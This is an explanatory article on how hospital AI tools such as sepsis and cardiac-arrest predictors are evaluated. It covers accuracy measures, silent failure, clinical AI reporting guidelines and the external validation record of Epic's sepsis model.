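# Evidence that a clinical AI system is safe, and not only fast

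## How hospital AI tools work and how they can fail unnoticed

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient data to produce something a clinician would otherwise have to work out or write, such as a risk estimate, a scan reading or a draft note. Hospitals buy much of it to save time. Time saved is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the output is correct or whether patients do better. Researchers use several kinds of study to answer those harder questions, and the studies use the same few terms to describe accuracy and failure.

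Most hospital AI tools are one of three types. Prediction tools sit inside the electronic health record and turn a patient's data into a risk score, which the software usually recalculates every few minutes or hours. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) lists readmission risk and early detection of disease among the uses. ASTP, the US federal health technology office that published the brief, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with the record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 82% reported evaluating its accuracy and 79% reported evaluating or monitoring it after installation, according to Healthcare Dive. These figures come from a questionnaire, and a "yes" could mean anything from a brief look at the vendor's figures to a year of local testing.

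Scan-reading software marks suspected findings on an image or moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's queue. Such radiology tools made up 1,039 of just over 1,300 entries on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices in December 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*.

Language models, the newest of these tools, write visit notes, summarise long records and draft replies to patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that, of 2,174 US hospitals surveyed, 31.5% had generative AI in the health record in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. A drafted summary can leave out an allergy or include a diagnosis that nobody made. Errors like these don't sort neatly into true and false alarms, so standard accuracy measures suit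 risk scores and scan readers better than text.

### From a vital sign to an alert

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a tool used on the general wards of Korean hospitals. Its data feed consists of four vital signs (bedside measurements such as pulse and temperature). Whenever staff record any one of them, the software calculates a new score and displays it in the patient's record, next to the hospital's existing warning scores. When the score reaches the alert threshold of 90, the software alerts the bedside nurse and the responsible physician. That threshold corresponds roughly to 5 or more on the National Early Warning Score, a points total that many hospitals compute from vital signs.

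The software's role ended once it sent an alert. What happened next depended on the nurse and physician who saw it. Staff had been trained in what a high score means and how they might respond, but the hospitals introduced no mandatory response. None of the hospitals had a rapid response team before the tool arrived.

Something can go wrong at every step. The score changes only when there are new measurements, so if nobody takes a patient's pulse for six hours, it stays the same for that time. The people who choose the threshold can pick one that doesn't suit their ward. A busy nurse may close an alert without reading it, in which case it has no effect on the patient's care.

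Tools for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually use more than vital signs. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* also lists laboratory results, medication records and nursing documentation. The extra data may allow an earlier warning, but each added data feed is another connection that can break.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Take 10,000 hospital admissions, 3.3% of them with sepsis, and a tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%:

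| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 198 | 1,160 | 1,358 |
| No alert | 132 | 8,510 | 8,642 |
| Total | 330 | 9,670 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. Here it is 198 out of 1,358, or just under 15%. Staff would answer about six false alarms for every real case, and 132 patients with sepsis would get no alert.

An 88% specificity sounds respectable, so the low PPV surprises people. It follows from how rare sepsis is:

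PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Because only 330 patients have sepsis and 9,670 do not, even a small error rate in the second group produces far more false alerts than true ones. If the same tool were used in a unit where 10% of patients have sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would rise to about 36%. A PPV reported without the prevalence is therefore a poor guide to how the tool would perform elsewhere. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that independent validation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found a PPV of 12%, below the 15% in this example, and a sensitivity of 33%.

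Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* cites two sepsis models near opposite ends of this trade-off. Giannini and colleagues' model had a sensitivity of only 26% and a specificity of 98%, while Yang and colleagues' had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%. Applied to the same 10,000 admissions, Giannini's figures would give 86 true alerts and 193 false ones, with 244 missed patients. Yang's would miss only 33 patients but give nearly 3,500 false alerts. The two teams studied different patients, so these figures don't show which model is better. Which is safer depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many alarms a ward can answer before staff start ignoring them. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, doesn't help with that choice, because a tool that never raised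 an alert would still be 96.7% accurate.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, this means pairing each of the 330 sepsis patients with each of the 9,670 others, about 3.2 million pairs, and counting how often the sepsis patient scores higher. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a review of 98 AI models for sepsis with a pooled AUROC of 0.87, and warns that the models differed in their definitions, patients and validation methods. It adds that a hospital also needs to know the PPV, calibration and alert frequency. A model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how common the condition is or where the hospital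 sets the threshold.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten turns out to have the condition. If a fault halves every predicted risk, the patients keep their order, so the AUROC, which measures discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk), stays the same. But if the hospital alerts staff at 6%, they no longer get alerts for patients whose true risk is between 6% and 12%. A milder version of this happens in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chi and colleagues in which calibration deteriorated while discrimination held fairly steady.

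### Failures that nobody notices

A silent failure is a drop in a tool's performance that produces no error message and that its users do not notice. For example, a hospital laboratory might rename its lactate test, a blood test that helps to reveal sepsis. If the prediction tool could no longer find the result, it might substitute a normal value. It would still produce a score for every patient, but the scores would be a little too low for the sickest ones. When an alert did not appear, ward staff could not tell whether the tool had missed a sick patient or the patient was doing well.

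Dataset shift is a difference between the data on which developers built a model and the data it now receives. Say a hospital opens a cancer unit. Chemotherapy changes these patients' blood counts, and the developers had few such patients to learn from, so a pattern that meant infection in the old data may now mean treatment. Every feed works as designed. (Statisticians divide shift into formal types, according to which part of the data has changed.)

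Shift often causes silent failure, and a hospital-wide average can hide it. If the new unit accounts for 5% of sepsis cases and the tool's sensitivity there falls from 60% to 20%, sensitivity across the hospital falls only from 60% to 58%, a drop few people would investigate. Kore and colleagues, whose work El Arab and colleagues reviewed, found clinically meaningful drift in the data without any obvious fall in aggregate performance. Shift does not always make a tool worse. The same review includes a tool, monitored by Schinkel and colleagues, whose performance stayed stable as its clinical surroundings changed.

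Automation bias is the tendency of people using a tool to follow its advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it did not flag. For example, a nurse thinks a patient looks grey and unwell and would normally call the doctor, but she sees a low score and waits two hours. Evidence from live use is sparse. El Arab and colleagues found 18 studies of clinical AI after development that met their criteria, and among these Rohren and colleagues documented a single "probable" automation-bias event. A laboratory-style study of brain MRI in the same review found that help from a language model improved diagnosis on average and made reading more efficient, but also led readers to change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

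Hospitals should worry most about an AI tool that goes wrong after staff have come to rely on it. Staff learn to rely on a tool when it performs well for a long time, and they then probably won't notice that it has gone wrong, though they might if they checked every score against their own judgement.

### From a faster output to a better outcome

Suppose a vendor reports that its sepsis tool raises an alert two hours before staff usually suspect the condition. Those two hours help a patient only if a whole chain holds:

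1. The output comes sooner.
2. It is right.
3. Staff act sooner because of it.
4. They act on the right patients.
5. Those patients do better.

Timing the output tests only whether it came sooner, and the comparison has to be with what staff already knew. If doctors had started antibiotics for 100 of the 198 correctly flagged patients before the alert appeared, all 198 would still count towards the tool's sensitivity, but staff would have learned something new about only 98.

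A process measure records what staff did or how quickly they did it. Researchers use one, such as time to antibiotics, to find out whether staff act sooner. An outcome measure records what happened to the patient, such as death or a missed cancer. A process measure can improve when outcomes do not. A ward that gave antibiotics at every alert would shorten the time to treatment for patients with sepsis, but it would also give unnecessary drugs to some of the 1,160 patients without it. If each false alert took ten minutes to check, the checks would take about 193 hours of staff time, and measuring time to antibiotics would not show which other patients had waited meanwhile.

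Evidence that clinical AI tools improve patient outcomes is scarcer than evidence that they predict well. *Transforming sepsis management* describes early-warning models for sepsis as strong predictors with limited evidence of better clinical outcomes. Even a study that records deaths can be hard to interpret. Patients had better outcomes when clinicians responded promptly to alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, but *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that the observational design cannot establish that the alert caused the difference. Clinicians may respond fastest on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose illness is easiest to recognise and treat. Good results in one kind of evaluation cannot substitute for results in another, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, by Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds: monitoring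 the model's technical performance, watching whether an initial clinical benefit appears to last, and estimating the tool's causal effect on patient outcomes.

Diagnostic skill does not by itself show that an AI system is safe to deploy. In the study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians using textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

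That is strong evidence that the system can be right, given good information. But the information came from a simulation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which a second language model answered each question and made up plausible results for tests missing from the original case. None of the patients in the complex cases was healthy, so the researchers could not measure false positives. A simulation also could not reveal a broken data feed or show what a tired physician does with a confident wrong answer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

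## What reporting guidelines make a study disclose

A hospital can check a tool's sensitivity, calibration and threshold only if the people who studied the tool published them. Authors often leave details out, and a reader can't tell whether a missing detail hides a problem or just didn't fit the word limit. A reporting guideline lists what authors should state when they publish a particular kind of study. Authors usually submit the paper with a checklist giving the page on which each item appears.

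The list sets no minimum for the quality of the research. Researchers who build a sepsis model on 2,000 admissions and test it on the same 2,000 meet the reporting requirement if they say so plainly, although the test is close to worthless because the model has already learned from those patients. To mark the study down, a reader would need a risk-of-bias tool, a set of questions for judging whether a study's design or analysis has distorted its result. Safety standards, by contrast, apply to the product and its maker. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators commonly expect controls on drift and a plan for managing software changes. A journal checklist can't enforce either, so a buyer can't conclude that a tool is safe because a study of it followed the guideline.

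### From testing a model to running a trial

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the current reporting guideline for studies of prediction tools and replaced a 2015 version. Its 27 items cover studies that build a model and studies that test one. Several would help expose dataset shift. Researchers have to identify differences between the development data and the evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Those testing a model also have to compare the patients in the two datasets on the important variables. If a hospital had opened a cancer unit since the developers collected their data, that comparison ought to show the resulting change in patients.

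TRIPOD+AI is weaker on broken inputs. Every study must explain how it handled its own missing data, but only studies that develop a model must describe what should happen in practice when an input is poor or unavailable, and what users must do with the data. A hospital team testing a model it has bought can omit both, though it is well placed to find out what the software does when a laboratory renames its lactate test. No item requires a study to report the model's version either.

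STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test of whether scan-reading software finds the bleeds that a panel of radiologists has confirmed. EQUATOR Network's library record, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025), dates the guideline to 15 September 2025. A research team's completed form, *AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*, paraphrases its 40 items, 14 of them new for AI. Under the new items, researchers report an analysis of the software's errors, how any external dataset differs from the original one, and whether they stored the software's outputs for others to audit. An outsider could find a failure in stored outputs that the study team missed.

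Under a revised STARD-AI item, studies should report eligibility criteria for their data as well as their patients. Software tested only on sharp, complete scans may do worse on those from a busy emergency department, and without this item a reader might never learn that the researchers had excluded blurred scans.

DECIDE-AI, from May 2022, is for studies of early, small-scale use with real patients. The full checklist appears in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025). DECIDE-AI covers silent failure and automation bias more fully than the other guidelines for prediction and diagnostic tools. Authors must give the system's version, explain how they handled missing or low-quality inputs, and list any changes made to the system during the study, with dates and reasons. They must also report the rate and apparent cause of malfunctions, how often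 users agreed with the system, and whether any users changed their minds because of it.

If nurses agree with a tool in 95 of 100 cases, the tool may be nearly always right, or the nurses may rarely question it. If the researchers also find that the tool was wrong in 10 of the 100 cases, then the nurses accepted at least five wrong outputs. Whether the tool misled them depends on what they thought before they saw its output, which is why the item on changed minds matters.

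SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, add AI items to the general checklists for trials. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial starts, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of the results. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) lists the 15 AI items in SPIRIT-AI and the 14 in CONSORT-AI. Both sets include the version of the algorithm, how poor or unavailable inputs are handled, and the analysis of performance errors. A reader who has both the protocol and the report can see whether a team planned an error analysis and then dropped it.

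Some CONSORT-AI items require less than their names suggest. Authors can satisfy the error analysis item without doing an analysis if they justify its absence. The item on human–AI interaction covers the handling of input data, such as whether a nurse has to type in a value and what training that takes. Another item covers how the outputs contributed to clinical decisions. No item requires a count of the wrong outputs that staff followed, so a trial could comply fully without measuring automation bias.

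Language models fit these lists poorly, and Collins and colleagues did not consider them when they wrote TRIPOD+AI. Two guidelines from 2025 fill part of the gap. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop, tune or evaluate a language model. TRIPOD-LLM covers tuning, prompts, outputs and updates, according to Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. They found no guideline written specifically for randomised trials of generative AI, so CONSORT-AI remains the benchmark for those trials. CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a hospital or vendor gives the model. Two hospitals could run the same version of a model with different instructions and get different notes, so the version number doesn't fully identify what a trial tested.

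### Judging the study as well as the paper

PROBAST+AI is the risk-of-bias tool that goes with TRIPOD+AI. The title of the 2021 *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* and risk-of-bias tool shows that the two were planned as separate instruments. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* dates the finished tool to 2025. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, reviewers use it to judge a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and whether the study applies to their question. The sepsis model tested on its own 2,000 patients would fail the analysis part of that assessment.

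Reviewers use QUADAS-3 to assess studies of diagnostic accuracy. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that a companion tool, QUADAS-C, is for comparisons, including those of doctors reading scans with and without AI.

A study can be rated at low risk of bias even when it omits information on a reporting checklist. *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* reviewed 36 studies of AI for knee MRI. The studies met 70.1% of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for imaging studies, but only 10.8% explained how they handled missing data. The reviewers nonetheless rated 75% of the studies at low risk of bias overall. They may have had good reason to think that few scans were missing, but bias from missing data is hard to rule out when so few studies explain how they handled it.

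### No rule for speed claims

TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI contain no AI-specific item on time saved. None requires a study that reports a gain in speed to report accuracy and harm alongside it. STARD-AI has an item about time, but it covers the interval between the AI test and the reference test that checks it.

The general CONSORT checklist requires trial reports to give results for every primary and secondary outcome, and all important harms in each group. A trial with reading time as its primary outcome should therefore report harms, but it doesn't have to report accuracy. For example, a trial of note-writing software could report the minutes saved per visit, state that no patient came to harm, give the software's version and explain that no error analysis was planned. It could satisfy the relevant items even if nobody had checked whether the notes were right.

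### What authors still leave out

The newest adherence review is by Ko and colleagues, who checked 74 reports of generative-AI trials, with 24,150 participants between them, against CONSORT-AI. Zhong and colleagues did the same for 19 trials of various kinds of AI in primary care. Their counts for the items most relevant to hidden failures were:

| Item reported | Ko and colleagues: generative AI | Zhong and colleagues: primary care |
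|---|---|---|
| Which input data were eligible | 3 of 73 (4%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| Handling of poor or missing inputs | 0 of 72 (0%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Version of the algorithm | 17 of 74 (23%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Human role in handling inputs | 25 of 74 (34%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Analysis of errors | 27 of 74 (36%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Access to the tool or its code | 31 of 74 (42%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |

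The columns aren't directly comparable. Ko and colleagues split each item into questions and counted it as reported only if a paper answered every one that applied. The item on poor inputs had up to eight questions, so the zero means that no paper answered all that applied, though some may have answered a few. The item also suits a chatbot less well than a risk score, because it isn't obvious what counts as a poor-quality input when a patient types a vague question. Even so, both reviews found that authors seldom explain what happens when the input data are bad, although many silent failures start with bad data.

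A high overall score can hide a missing item. Ko and colleagues cite an earlier review of 65 AI trials in which median adherence to CONSORT-AI was 90%. A trial that omits only the item on poor inputs still reports 13 of the 14 AI items, or 93%.

Reporting looks worse in early clinical studies. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, against the DECIDE-AI guideline. The studies met 84.7% of the generic items, such as stating their outcomes, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. None described how the researchers identified malfunctions or looked for risks to patients, or how users learned to work with the system. The comparison is partly unfair because many of the papers came out before DECIDE-AI. The reviewers also took patients' informed consent as the sign of a live evaluation, so their sample probably includes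 studies in which no clinician used the software.

Hospitals often have to rely on a vendor's documentation instead of a journal article, and guidelines written for journal authors have little influence on companies that don't publish papers. In 2022 Lu and colleagues checked the documentation for 12 widely used models from Epic, the health-record company, against 15 reporting guidelines. According to López Medina's summary in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026), the documentation followed the guidelines inconsistently, particularly on external validation, uncertainty, monitoring and fairness.

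### A completed checklist

The CONCERN trial tested an early-warning system for hospital patients that draws on nurses' record-keeping. If a nurse checks a patient's vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires a check only every six, the software treats that as a sign of concern. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) includes the trial's completed CONSORT-AI checklist, which is a good example of careful compliance.

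The checklist itself contains hardly any facts. Each item has a pointer to a section of the paper or its supplement, and a single group of pointers covers all six items about the AI. According to those sections, the model was version 1.5 and recalculated each patient's score every hour from the previous 24 hours of records. The researchers had planned to release a new version every three months because nurses might change how they kept records once software was scoring patients on them, which would have been a dataset shift caused by the tool itself. After an interim analysis at the first site, they decided the model needed no update and kept the same version throughout.

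The supplement also describes an automatic check that sends an email if a variable stops reaching the model or the amount of data for it doesn't match past volumes. If a tool used lactate results and the test was renamed, a check like this would catch the problem because the number of results would fall to zero, but it would miss the shift caused by a new cancer unit because those patients' results would arrive in normal amounts.

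For the item on performance errors, the checklist points to the same part of the supplement, where the researchers define an error as a failure to generate a score every hour for an eligible patient. A fault in a web service caused this a few times, and the team restarted the predictions by hand. By that definition, a reassuring green score for a patient who then had a cardiac arrest is not an error. The team did not conceal the model's misses, since the accuracy figures are in a separate table, but its error analysis leaves them out.

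The trial's entry for harms to patients points to the same passage, which describes the software, its display and staff training, but reports no analysis of patient harm. Deaths and other patient outcomes are among the trial's main results, but a reader who saw only that the harms row had an entry would wrongly assume that it led to an analysis of harm.

### How far the checklists go

López Medina's review covers 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI, found in searches up to February 2026. Only 11.4% met the review's standard for validation that matched the intended use. To meet it, a framework had to require testing on independent external data and take account of the study's design.

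That percentage is easy to misquote because it refers to 5 of the 44 frameworks that the review rated on validation, not to the share of AI tools that have been properly validated. It is also unreliable. The review's text names six frameworks as examples of the five, and its table gives one of the six the rating "wrong". The 46 include a manual on writing prompts for public health and a review of AI in dental education, neither of which would be expected to set rules for external validation. TRIPOD+AI is rated "not reported" for every performance category, even though authors who follow it must specify how they measured discrimination and calibration.

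About 88% of the 46 frameworks were for research rather than for deciding whether a tool is ready for clinical use. Human oversight was the ethical principle they covered least, at 24.4%. Only two had been empirically validated, and most of the field's checklists rest on expert agreement about what ought to help.

Disclosure is still worthwhile. STARD-AI calls for a table of the AI's results against the reference standard. From its four counts (true and false positives and negatives), a hospital can calculate sensitivity and specificity and estimate the positive predictive value at its own prevalence. It can't do this from overall accuracy alone. Critics can object to CONCERN's definition of an error because the researchers published it. Guidelines for protocols may help earlier, since a team that has to describe its procedure for bad inputs has a chance to notice that it doesn't have one.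 Few teams seem to have taken that chance so far. Of the 21 primary-care protocols that Zhong and colleagues examined, two included such a procedure and five had a plan for finding errors.

There is little evidence that the guidelines change what authors write. In Ko and colleagues' review, only 9 of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine did better on human–AI interaction and data sharing, but large technical gaps remained, and authors who cite a guideline may already be more careful. Longer checklists could also discourage authors, a risk that *Mapping and Quality Appraisal* raises about STARD-AI.

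The more serious objection is that a study can follow the guidelines and still be badly designed. A team could test a model on old records from the hospital where it was built, choose a threshold that made it look good, disclose all of this and meet every applicable item. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. A hospital has good reason to ask questions about an incomplete paper, but even when the paper is complete, someone with a risk-of-bias tool and some knowledge of the wards where the software will run needs to assess the study.

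Even a complete report of a strong study covers only a fixed period. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI do not address continuous monitoring of systems in use. DECIDE-AI covers changes made to a system during a study, but does not require later changes to be reported. If a laboratory renames its lactate test two years after publication, the hospital's tool will no longer work as the paper describes, even though the paper is still accurate about the version studied.

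## Validation on other hospitals' patients, and the Epic Sepsis Model

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or time that wasn't used to build it. Researchers collect the scores the software gave each patient, work out from the records who developed the condition and when, and check how well the two match. Several teams have done this for two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model at different hospitals. Their AUROCs range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Some of the spread reflects real differences between versions and hospitals, but a lot of it comes from how the researchers defined sepsis and which scores they counted.

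Epic Systems sells software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Version 1 of its sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic had 170 customers using the model by 2021, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

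### Two-thirds of cases missed

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. They examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at their academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in internal documents.

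At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the tool flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that if staff had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

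Singh's team also compared the tool with what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, all but 183 received antibiotics in time anyway (before sepsis set in or within three hours afterwards), as did 60% of the septic patients it missed. Treatment was late or absent for roughly 870 patients, and the tool flagged about a fifth of them, or one for every 38 alerts. Some press reports said the tool caught 7% of the patients clinicians had missed, but 183 is 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

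Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before going live. Epic added that the tool would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, a group the researchers had also cited. The company also pointed to a preprint from Colorado in which the model was more accurate than the hospital system's existing early warning score (MedCity News, 2021).

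A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but the model would still have missed at least 67% of sepsis cases, which is a lot. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUROC of 0.63. EHRIntelligence reported on later research in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but left too many cases undetected and delayed detection.

The model performed poorly in Houston as well as in Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments there, also with a threshold of 6. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, they found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. For half of the septic patients who had an alert, it came after sepsis had begun. The alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart,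 which may have added to the delay.

Performance also varied with the kind of patient a hospital treats. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A cancer centre could not have learned this from a vendor's average across three health systems.

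### Billing codes or clinical criteria

No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so every study needs a rule for deciding. Epic's developers counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that clinicians miss sepsis.

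If 100 patients have sepsis and doctors recognise 80 of them, a rule that defines sepsis by billing counts the other 20 as patients without sepsis. A model is then not penalised for missing those 20, and flagging them counts as 20 false alarms. MedCity News quotes the criticism that version 1 had learned to find the patients who "will be billed for sepsis".

The Michigan team defined sepsis using clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said only that the team and Epic defined sepsis and its onset differently, not that Epic had miscalculated.

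Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the rule can matter. They ran version 2 at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff the scores, then judged the same scores for the same 198,494 encounters by three definitions:

| Definition and main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
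|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the definition of sepsis, with the same software and the same patients. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV, partly because so few patients met its criteria. When a hospital compares two products by their published AUROCs, the difference may come from how sepsis was defined for each.

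### Predictors that carry a doctor's suspicion

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders antibiotics. At 9:20 the model recalculates its score, which rises because of the order. At 10:00 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A validation that includes every score before 10:00 would count this as 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

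Researchers call this label leakage. Removing antibiotics from the model's inputs may not fix it, because doctors also order lactate tests and blood cultures when they suspect sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much version 1 depended on late scores. They took the highest score before a cut-off in each of 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off excluded every score that came after an order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

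| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had sepsis, so it doesn't measure prediction, yet Kamran and colleagues note that other institutions had reported strong results by counting scores from the whole stay. Even the second row makes the tool look better than it is, because in 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

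Leakage doesn't account for the whole fall in version 1's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Records also contain less information earlier in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Subtracting that drop of 0.09 from version 1's drop of 0.15 leaves about 0.06 that leakage might explain. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that early sepsis is hard to predict even without leakage.

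The way the study counted scores may also have made the tool look worse. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, and their scores stopped counting then or earlier. For patients who had neither sepsis nor any of the orders, the study used the highest score from the entire stay. Stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours, which gave more chances for a high score. An AUROC of 0.47 therefore doesn't show that the software really rated patients without sepsis as sicker. It is still strong evidence that version 1 gave little help to doctors who had not yet acted.

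In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that organisations using the same model in clinical settings had published on its positive effects for patients. Those reports could be right even if the accuracy figures are poor, but supporting them takes a different kind of study from one that measures accuracy.

### Version 2 at four health systems

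Epic had by then replaced the model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that, according to company documents, Epic advised hospitals to train the new model on their own data before using it and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees. Developers trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection. The model still uses medication records as inputs, so leakage may still be a problem.

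*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, just after each had switched to it. The paper reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1. All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of septic patients.

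| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 ran silently alongside it on the same patients and had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%.

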